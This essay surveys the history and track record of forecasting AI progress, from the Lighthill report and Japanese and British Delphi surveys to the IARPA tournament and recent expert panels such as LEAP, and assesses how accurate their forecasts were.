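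The best reply came from Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex. He said that the general work had its own aim, to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, and that most of the useful ideas in automation and brain modelling had come from it. He wrote that "one simply cannot know at this stage" whether good rules of thumb could overcome the combinatorial explosion in large systems. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, made a similar objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complaining that Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity. McCarthy also blamed some of the failed predictions on researchers who believed that their own general scheme could solve any problem, and asked them to state their hopes more guardedly. He himself lost a £250 bet that a chess program would do much better by 1978.

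Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, largely agreed with Lighthill and suggested the name "cognitive science" for the part of the field worth keeping. But he had also fallen out with Donald Michie, who ran the Edinburgh department and wrote the angriest reply to Lighthill, so it is hard to tell how much of his agreement was about the science. In 1973 Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Most expected machines with adult human intelligence to take at least 20 years, and many at least 50. These forecasts proved more accurate than the bolder ones in the letters that had irritated Lighthill.

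According to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly, and confidence did not return for almost a decade. Lam, who had sat on a government research board, compared it to a jury he served on in the same period, saying that both groups were unsure and grateful for anybody with a strong opinion. He thought Lighthill's survey had the most effect on the great majority who had never read it. A government that gets its forecast from one independent person cannot tell how far to trust it, and a vivid verdict tends to draw attention away from the qualifications.

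### How a Delphi survey works

Delphi surveys draw on many experts, who answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own. RAND developed the method in the 1950s. Japan's Science and Technology Agency used it for a national survey in 1971, and the government has repeated the survey about every five years since, now through the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP).

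In a Delphi survey, a panel of specialists first lists possible developments, which the Japanese organisers call topics. A typical topic is "Practical use of therapeutic methods that prevent cancer metastasis". The organisers send the list to a large number of experts, who rate the importance of each topic and give the year in which they expect it. The organisers then send back the median year and the range containing the middle half of the answers, without naming the respondents, and ask everybody to answer again. The Japanese surveys end after two rounds, and the final median becomes the forecast.

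Here is an invented example. In 2000, seven experts estimate when a certain kind of machine will be in use.

| | Seven estimates | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2008, 2010, 2012, 2016, 2021, 2031, 2046 | 2016 | 2010 to 2031 |
| Round 2 | 2011, 2013, 2014, 2016, 2018, 2022, 2046 | 2016 | 2013 to 2022 |

After seeing the first results, five of the seven experts move towards the middle. The one who said 2046 refuses to move, and the one who said 2016 has no reason to, because that is already the median. The middle range shrinks from 21 years to nine, so the panel looks much more certain. If the machine arrives in 2028, the median was 12 years too early in both rounds, and only the first round's middle range included that year.

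Between Delphi rounds, the experts learned nothing new about the machine, only what other experts thought. The Science and Technology Agency acknowledged in its summary of the second survey, *技術予測調査報告書の概要* (1977), that people who lack confidence in their answers can be expected to side with the majority, and that this is why opinions converge. This shift will improve the forecast if the confident respondents know more and worsen it if they are merely more enthusiastic, but the convergence alone doesn't show which has happened.

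The effect is modest in practice. Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* reports that the second round of Japan's tenth survey moved the expected date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics. For about half, it narrowed the spread of answers to about five years.

Large numbers of respondents help less than one might hope, for a related reason. Averaging cancels out errors only to the extent that people make different ones. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ experts are worth only

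$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is not extreme for people who read the same journals, 2,000 experts are worth about 3.3. International agreement may mean little for the same reason. NISTEP compared Japanese and German answers in 1994 and found that the two countries' experts expected technologies at similar times, although they disagreed widely about how important some of them were. Perhaps both groups were well informed. They were also following the same scientific literature.

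### How many Japanese forecasts came true

Japan has checked its survey forecasts against what later happened, which few governments have done. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how expert panels classed each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realised. About 70% had been at least partly realised by the ninth survey, which finished in 2010. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering, a research body in Tokyo, gives the realisation rate for each survey after about twenty years.

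| Survey | Topics | Respondents | Fully realised | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of topics that came fully true fell with each survey, and topics rated "partly" realized make up most of the total. The institute attributes this to later surveys having more topics about basic understanding or widespread use. Widespread use depends on society as well as on the technology, and judges who can't decide tend to choose "partly".

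*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) reports a later check, based on firmer evidence, of 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s. The institute's staff searched for press releases and news reports showing that each topic had been realised, and put doubtful cases to NISTEP's network of experts and then to specialist panels. They again found that about 70% had been fully or partly realised.

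The checkers did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because they decided that it was often too hard to say exactly when something had happened. The 70% therefore does not measure whether the forecasts got the timing right. A development that experts expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2008 counts as a success, although the forecast would have misled a minister planning for 1985. The topics also have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. The rate covers only the questions that the panels thought of asking, so technologies that no panel imagined do not lower it.

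The surveys were good at identifying what people would want from computers. In 1971 respondents expected a worldwide real-time system for booking transport and hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. In 1992 they expected the public to search electronic libraries of text, pictures and film by 2005. All of this now exists, and Yokoo points out that the idea of the internet came well before the word. Respondents were worse at predicting how these services would come about. For 2004 they forecast an international network built on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, but the internet made it unnecessary. In the 1977 survey they also expected people to program computers by voice by 1996. The judges in 2009 marked this as unrealised because there was little need for it, but programmers now give spoken instructions to AI coding tools.

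In 1992 respondents expected "artificial intelligence technology that mimics the thought process in the brain" by 2017. The checkers classed this as partly realised at the end of 2009, so it appears in Yokoo's list of 13 developments that came more than five years early. But no computer in 2009 could hold a sensible conversation on a subject of the user's choosing. The wording was loose enough to allow almost any score, and here it made the forecast look too cautious when 2017 was, if anything, too early.

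Japan's surveys also show when experts were thinking about AI. In *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025), Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP searched the topics of every survey for the term. They found 13 topics in 1987, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 in 2001, 1 in 2005, none in 2010, 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. Panels write the topics a few years before publication, and Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to booms in AI research that had already begun.

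Two years after the survey with no AI topics, researchers at the University of Toronto started the present AI boom with AlexNet, an image-recognition program that showed how powerful neural networks could be. A search for one term will miss topics about, say, speech or translation, but it is still fairly clear that panels asked about AI when it was already fashionable. The number of questions therefore followed progress and did not predict it.

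The questions also changed. In the 1987 survey they included a workstation that would do a secretary's job and a home adviser for parents and children. By 2015 they included a program that could understand a discussion and join in, one that could teach foreign languages, and an AI small enough to carry around. These were good descriptions of things people now do with chatbots, but each appeared as a separate invention, and no topic before 2025 described a single system that would learn all these skills from text. The 2025 list included a general-purpose AI better than human experts, but by then OpenAI's ChatGPT had been public for more than two years.

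No company controlled the Japanese surveys. The government chose the panels, and the respondents came from universities, public institutes and firms of many kinds. The surveys' evidence was more independent of developers than that of almost any later exercise. But the surveys had no way of noticing when a field's methods changed. Yokoo makes this point about cloning. Shortly before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, respondents had forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. She thinks that the median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming, and that the Delphi method is generally unsuited to discontinuous change.

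### Optimism about one's own field

Delphi surveys need specialists, who tend to expect too much of their own subject. Tichy (2004), in *The Over-Optimism among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, tested this on an Austrian Delphi survey in which people rated their own knowledge of each topic. Those who claimed the most expertise were more optimistic than the others. Brandes (2009), in *The UK Technology Foresight Programme*, reviewed expert estimates from a 1994 British survey and found them too optimistic.

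In Japan's 1977 survey, experts expected a practical way to stop cancer spreading within 16 years. The 1982, 1987 and 1992 surveys each put similar questions to two separate panels, and the answer was always between 15 and 21 years away. Because the expected date kept moving back as time passed, these forecasts were really judgments that the goal was difficult and worth pursuing.

Experts' optimism about their own subjects has several likely causes. People who doubt a subject's prospects don't usually devote their careers to it. Those who stay see their own laboratory's progress every day but see less of the costs, regulations and indifferent customers that slow a product down. They may also have grants to defend. In Japan, the government also wanted the forecasts to guide research policy and companies' plans. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*,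 call the survey a basic tool for planning research, and they studied its reliability for that reason. A scientist who knows that a high rating and an early date may attract money to a topic has some reason to give them.

Governments can't correct expert forecasts simply by adding a few years to every date. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life sciences developments to come after 2010, but by the end of 2009 the checkers judged that 29 of them had at least partly come true. Some of this is probably lenient marking, but Yokoo still warns against assuming that a subject must take a long time because it always has. Adding years would improve forecasts for some subjects, such as cancer metastasis, and worsen them for others, such as gene therapy, and nobody knew in advance which subjects would speed up. AI moved from the first group to the second between about 2012 and 2022.

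### Britain's Technology Foresight, 1994 to 2004

Britain adopted the Delphi method later than Japan and for a different purpose. A 1993 white paper on science announced Technology Foresight, a programme meant to bring companies and scientists together and to help the government choose where to spend its research money. In 1994 the Office of Science and Technology set up 15 panels, each covering a part of the economy such as chemicals, health or information technology, and deliberately gave a large share of the seats to people from industry. The panels consulted widely and ran a national Delphi survey, but the results came too late for some panels to make much use of them.

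The panels reported in 1995. Their priorities for computing were mainly networks, software and easier ways for people to communicate with machines. These were sensible choices for the 1990s, and companies selling such products were well placed to suggest them. The programme did not single out AI as a technology that would change the other sectors, or predict that machines would learn general skills from text. Panels organised by industry are good at identifying what their customers will need, but are less likely to consider a technology that has no industry yet.

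A second round of panels from 1999 covered so much that the government replaced the panels in 2002 with a few longer projects. One of the first two, on natural and artificial cognitive systems, brought together neuroscientists and computer scientists, mostly from British universities, to review what each field knew about subjects such as memory, language and the senses, and what the other might learn from it. The government was now funding an attempt to connect brain research with automation, thirty years after Lighthill had told another part of the state that such a connection was not working.

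The Cognitive Systems project, which ended in 2004, depended very little on companies. Its scientists took learning seriously and knew about neural networks, which brought the project closer than any earlier British exercise to the ideas that mattered. But they expected progress to come from understanding the brain. The advance that followed came more from training fairly simple networks on very large amounts of data, using chips designed for video games. The project gave no dates or probabilities, so it cannot be scored, and it did not describe a system that would learn general abilities from text.

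### From robot rights to the 2016 report on AI

In the mid-2000s the government added a Horizon Scanning Centre. In December 2006 the centre published a large collection of short papers, many commissioned from the consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI. A paper on the future of robots attracted the most attention. It considered what might follow if machines became truly intelligent, and suggested that within 20 to 50 years robots might have legal rights, with duties such as paying tax and perhaps military service.

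Some British roboticists objected that the paper was sensational and had little basis in their science. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, since nothing in the laboratories of 2006 supported a date. The paper was more defensible as a scan, because scans are supposed to collect unlikely possibilities. Its fault was that it discussed the legal status of humanoid machines and left out the developments that might come before them. Readers in Whitehall would have learned nothing from it about the technology that arrived, which was software without a body that could write, program and answer questions.

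The next review was of horizon scanning itself. Sir Jon Day, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, reported in 2013 that departments did a good deal of scanning but often duplicated one another's work, and that too little of it reached decision-makers. He proposed that the Cabinet Office coordinate scanning under a group of the most senior officials. He was reviewing how the work was organised, so he made no forecast about AI.

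The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee examined the new arrangements in 2014 and complained that the programme published too little, was too confined to officials and made poor use of outside experts, including those who already worked with GO-Science. Later that year the government combined the Cabinet Office team with GO-Science's horizon-scanning staff.

The complaint about insularity mattered more for AI than the committee could have known, because a scanning programme that talked mainly to other officials could easily miss the work at DeepMind, even though the laboratory was a short journey from the Cabinet Office. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and trained programs to play many different video games. Google bought it in 2014. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) dates British concern about catastrophic risks from AI to around 2012 and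 traces it to impressive work by companies such as DeepMind.

By 2016 AI was prominent enough that the government didn't need a scan to notice it. In March a DeepMind program called AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In October the same Commons committee published a report on robotics and AI, after hearing from academics and companies including Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its members worried about bias and wanted careful scrutiny, but thought more study should come before regulation. In November GO-Science published *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Implications for the Future of Decision Making*.

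The 2016 GO-Science report on artificial intelligence clearly explained how machine learning programs of the time found patterns in data. It also discussed what this meant for public services, jobs, privacy and the responsibility of officials who act on a computer's advice. The report drew on published research and systems already in use, not on developers' predictions, but it made hardly any predictions of its own. The programs it described each performed one task, such as sorting images or estimating a risk, after training on data for that task. It did not suggest that a single program might learn to do hundreds of different jobs from ordinary text.

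The House of Lords committee on AI went further in April 2018, when it discussed machines far more capable than people and concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane". Two months later OpenAI published the first of its GPT models, a network trained to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. With a little further training for each task, it set new records on 9 of 12 tests of language understanding.

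The British reports missed this even though a similar method was already public. Two Google researchers, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, had published it in 2015, on a smaller scale. An official who read their paper would still have needed to guess that the method would keep improving with more text and computing power, which hardly anyone outside a few laboratories was measuring in 2016.

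## Forecasting tournaments and their record on AI, 2011 to 2026

A Delphi panel could predict that a machine would arrive in 2016 without saying how sure it was, so nobody could properly score the forecast. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began paying for a forecasting contest with answers that anyone could score. In 2002 those agencies had reported with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong, and they kept no record of how often their confident judgements turned out right.

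### How the IARPA tournament worked

IARPA funded five research teams, mostly from universities. From September 2011 to June 2015, it asked them all the same questions, about 500 in total, on subjects such as elections, wars, treaties and prices. Every morning each team submitted a probability for every open question, using any method it liked. IARPA averaged the scores over the days a question stayed open, so teams scored better if they reached the right answer early.

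Each question needed a deadline, a way of settling the answer and unambiguous wording. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led one of the teams, tested the wording by whether a clairvoyant could answer the question without asking what it meant. One early question was whether the European Union would officially grant Serbia candidate status by 31 December 2011. The EU did so on 1 March 2012, so the answer was "no", and anyone who had put the chance at 90% got a very bad score for being two months out. This is harsh, but it prevents forecasters from moving the deadline afterwards to avoid being wrong.

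IARPA scored forecasts with the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If an event happens, a forecast of 50% scores $(0.5-1)^2 = 0.25$ and a forecast of 5% scores $(0.05-1)^2 = 0.90$. If it does not happen, the 5% forecast scores 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. Low forecasts therefore score very well when events are rare, and always forecasting 5% beats always forecasting 50% as long as fewer than 27.5% of the events happen.

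Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Someone who believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$ expects a score of $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$, which is lowest when $p=q$. Published results from the tournament usually add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

### What the Good Judgment Project found

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, was based at the University of Pennsylvania, where he ran it with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers. To combine their answers, the project's statisticians took an average that gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts. They then moved the result away from 50%, using a formula such as

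$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

with $a$ greater than 1. If $a$ is 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that ten people who each say 70% for different reasons have more evidence between them than any one of them has. If all ten have read the same article, the adjustment is a mistake.

IARPA wanted teams to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth. The Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA dropped the other teams. In the project's experiments, an hour's training in probability made volunteers about 10% more accurate. Those who worked in teams were about 23% more accurate than those who worked alone, perhaps because they shared reasons and sources. People in a Delphi survey mostly see one another's numbers.

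After each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, far more than would be expected by chance. Press reports said they were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, but the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market with little trading. The project's own volunteers seem to have done no better than the analysts when they also used a market, so much of the advantage probably came from how the project combined its forecasts.

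The tournament showed that a government could buy good forecasts from people with no stake in the outcome and no special access. But most of its questions closed within a year, and most things stay the same over a few months, so volunteers who learned to expect little change scored well.

### Forecasts of AI, 2019 to 2022

Private funders paid for the early AI tournaments. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, commissioned forecasts on 111 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and 69 had a clear answer by June 2023 (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

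The forecasts that most damaged confidence in outside forecasters came in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned them from Hypermind, a company that runs prediction contests for money. Two of the benchmarks he chose were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics. The best AI scores at the time were about 7% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The forecasters expected these to rise to 13% and 57% by June 2022, but they reached 50% and 68%. The forecasters had not expected a score of 50% on MATH until 2025.

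Their forecasts for Steinhardt's other two benchmarks were much closer. They expected 73% on a test of recognising actions in video, and the result was 75%. On a test of recognising images altered to fool the program, they expected 70% and the result was 67%. The large errors were therefore confined to language models. The MATH result also came very late, when Google published the score of its Minerva model in the last days of June 2022. A week earlier, the forecast of 13% would probably have looked too high. Google's researchers knew about Minerva before anybody at Hypermind could.

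In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, spent four months refining their forecasts alone and in teams (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They could win prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

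By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| The scores that language models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The scores they reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
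| The scores they reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the Olympiad forecast is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Across the four questions, the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes. Applying the Good Judgment Project's adjustment to that average, with $a$ at 2, would have lowered it to 1.1%. The adjustment worked well on geopolitics but would have made the error worse here, because the forecasters erred in the same direction.

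Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, and even the median did no better than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

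The tournament also produced much longer-range forecasts, which nobody can score yet. The superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour test of seeming human was 2060. The median among AI experts, only nine of whom answered, was 2046. During the tournament the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because of better arguments, or because people tend to move towards the majority view, as seen in Delphi surveys. Hadshar also notes that forecasters' answers were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, at 50% or more by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end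 of 2072.

### Predictions for 2025

Outsiders did much better on the survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran for 2025. Epoch AI scored the 421 respondents' answers.

| Measure | Best figure when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
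| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

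The respondents were an unusual group of outsiders, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Nearly three-quarters had worked or studied in the field, most of those for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

A developer's result also helped the respondents. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024, and the organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened. Respondents who knew about o3 were forecasting a rise from 24% to 40%, which is much easier than forecasting a rise from 2% to 40%.

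On some questions, the developer also determined the outcome. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier scores average 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about skill, but a government that used them to track danger would have been forecasting OpenAI's ratings of its own models.

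### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which is designed to survey the same people every month for at least three years. Most surveys of AI researchers question people once and never check their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), published that November, describes the design and first results. The panel had 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. It also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

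Each month the panel gets five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. For a quantity, such as a benchmark score, panelists usually give a middle estimate, a number they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and one it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn \$2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and good explanations. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 90 minutes for superforecasters.

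Only 20 of the 339 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. About 18% of the people invited worked at leading AI laboratories, but only 8% of those who responded did. To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the laboratory staff who replied, which hardly changed the results. That is reassuring only if the staff who replied think like those who did not, and the people who know most about unreleased models may be the least free to talk about them.

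Forecasts from the four kinds of expert differed little, and industry staff did not expect noticeably faster progress than the others. All the groups expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading companies did. The median expert thought that AI would help with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4%, and that its share of US electricity would reach 7%.

### A Millennium Prize Problem, solved within a year

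Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, panelists estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

In their explanations, the optimists pointed to the recent Olympiad gold medals and to Google DeepMind's prediction that it was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The pessimists thought Olympiad problems were the wrong comparison, because a gifted pupil can solve one in an afternoon with known techniques. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Others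 noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

On 8 September 2026, a week short of a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found a case in which the equations break down. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the case involves a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official problem allows. A computer can check a version of the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics and stressed that people and AI models had produced it together.

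LEAP's organisers might still have to mark the 2027 question "No" despite OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. For a "Yes", the Clay Institute must report that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial AI help. Three of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without it. The institute has a two-year wait, so it cannot accept OpenAI's proof before the autumn of 2028. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* also reports that OpenAI says it will not claim the prize. But LEAP's wording does not mention the prize, and on a looser reading a plain statement from the institute could settle the question earlier. Depending on the reading, a 10% forecast for 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.01 (for a "No") or 0.81 (for a "Yes").

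The forecasts for 2030 are a fairer test, since the two-year wait leaves room for a proof published as late as 2028. A median of 20% was too low for something that happened within 12 months, but this is only one event. The stronger evidence against the panel is the reasoning of the pessimists who thought the current kind of AI could not do such work at all. The optimists were closer, and many of them had relied on a company's prediction.

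Other crowds did not forecast faster progress. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) was December 2035, but the question required an AI working independently and a peer-reviewed paper, and only 17 people had answered. According to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people on the site had given a 40% chance at the end of 2024 that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved. Many of them evidently thought AI might solve it before humans did, but that this would take a long time.

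### A share is not a probability

The panel's best-known result came from its worst-designed question. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first misreported as the probability of rapid progress.

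*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) points out that a 23% share is different from a 23% chance. One panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but the first thinks that "rapid" has no chance of being the majority view. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

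Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, defended the format. Nobody can objectively measure "rapid progress", so the organisers score forecasts against the panel's own future vote, without which they could not reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't justify reporting the answer as a probability. In a later survey the organisers asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a real probability that they can score.

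Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was too ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that could load a dishwasher, and there was no option for stagnation. These options could have pushed people's answers upwards. Murphy replied that "best match" covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On this point, later events have favored the institute. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves hard problems in new ways, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. AI had passed that level, at least in mathematics, by September 2026, more than four years before the end of the forecast period.

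Bouchard was right to worry about wording in general. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events. A government that commissions a single question on a rare disaster could therefore greatly change the estimate by choosing a different answer format and examples.

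Summaries can also mislead ministers, who usually read them instead of the full report. In February 2026 the institute published the panel's views on when AI would match superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary was far more bullish than the full report. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter.

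### Were outsiders biased towards slowness?

Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. Their forecasts were too low on MATH and MMLU in both 2021 and 2022, and on the Olympiad, Cybench and OSWorld. They also underestimated companies' revenue. Their one sizeable overestimate was on SWE-bench Verified, by seven points.

LEAP may be repeating the pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked about the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's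 Mythos.

The same experts did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Their forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months as it rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, then only every two and a half to three years until it reached eight hours. Either they expected progress to slow abruptly in 2027, or they had not compared their two answers.

The people who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated progress in clean energy. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Delphi panels have shown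 the same kind of optimism. On AI, the superforecasters' training may have hurt their forecasts, since they had earned their reputations on questions where predicting little change was usually right.

The evidence that outside forecasters underestimate AI progress is weaker than the list of errors suggests. Language models improved much faster than expected after 2021, which raised the MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and Olympiad results together. The record therefore contains a few large surprises rather than a dozen independent ones. By 2025, the median forecast of people who followed AI closely was about right on two of five benchmarks, so a government that raised every outside forecast would have overshot on some of them.

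Forecasting tournaments cannot yet identify which forecasters deserve most trust about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views on long-term risks. LEAP's organisers hope that their own panel will eventually show such a link. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that earlier panels underestimated AI and describes how much LEAP's current panelists disagree. For planners, the most bullish quarter of forecasts is often more useful than the median. The most bullish quarter of LEAP's experts, for example, gave AI at least an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030.

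### Could a government run such a panel?

Cost is no obstacle. Paying every LEAP participant for 12 surveys a year would cost about \$870,000, excluding prizes and staff. That is about 4% of the Office of Technology Assessment's last full budget, and less after adjusting for inflation.

Governments have also run their own forecasting platforms. US intelligence agencies had an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020. Britain's Cabinet Office launched the forecasting platform Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and within a year about 1,300 people, mostly officials from many departments, had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. Neither was set up to forecast AI, but an official could add AI questions to such a platform within days.

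Good questions are harder to find. A tournament can miss whatever its organisers don't think to ask about, as the Japanese surveys did. A government would also need answers that do not come from the companies. For LEAP's electricity question, the institute had to estimate the starting figure itself because no official body publishes how much American electricity AI uses. A state can collect such statistics and run its own benchmarks, which a private institute cannot easily do.

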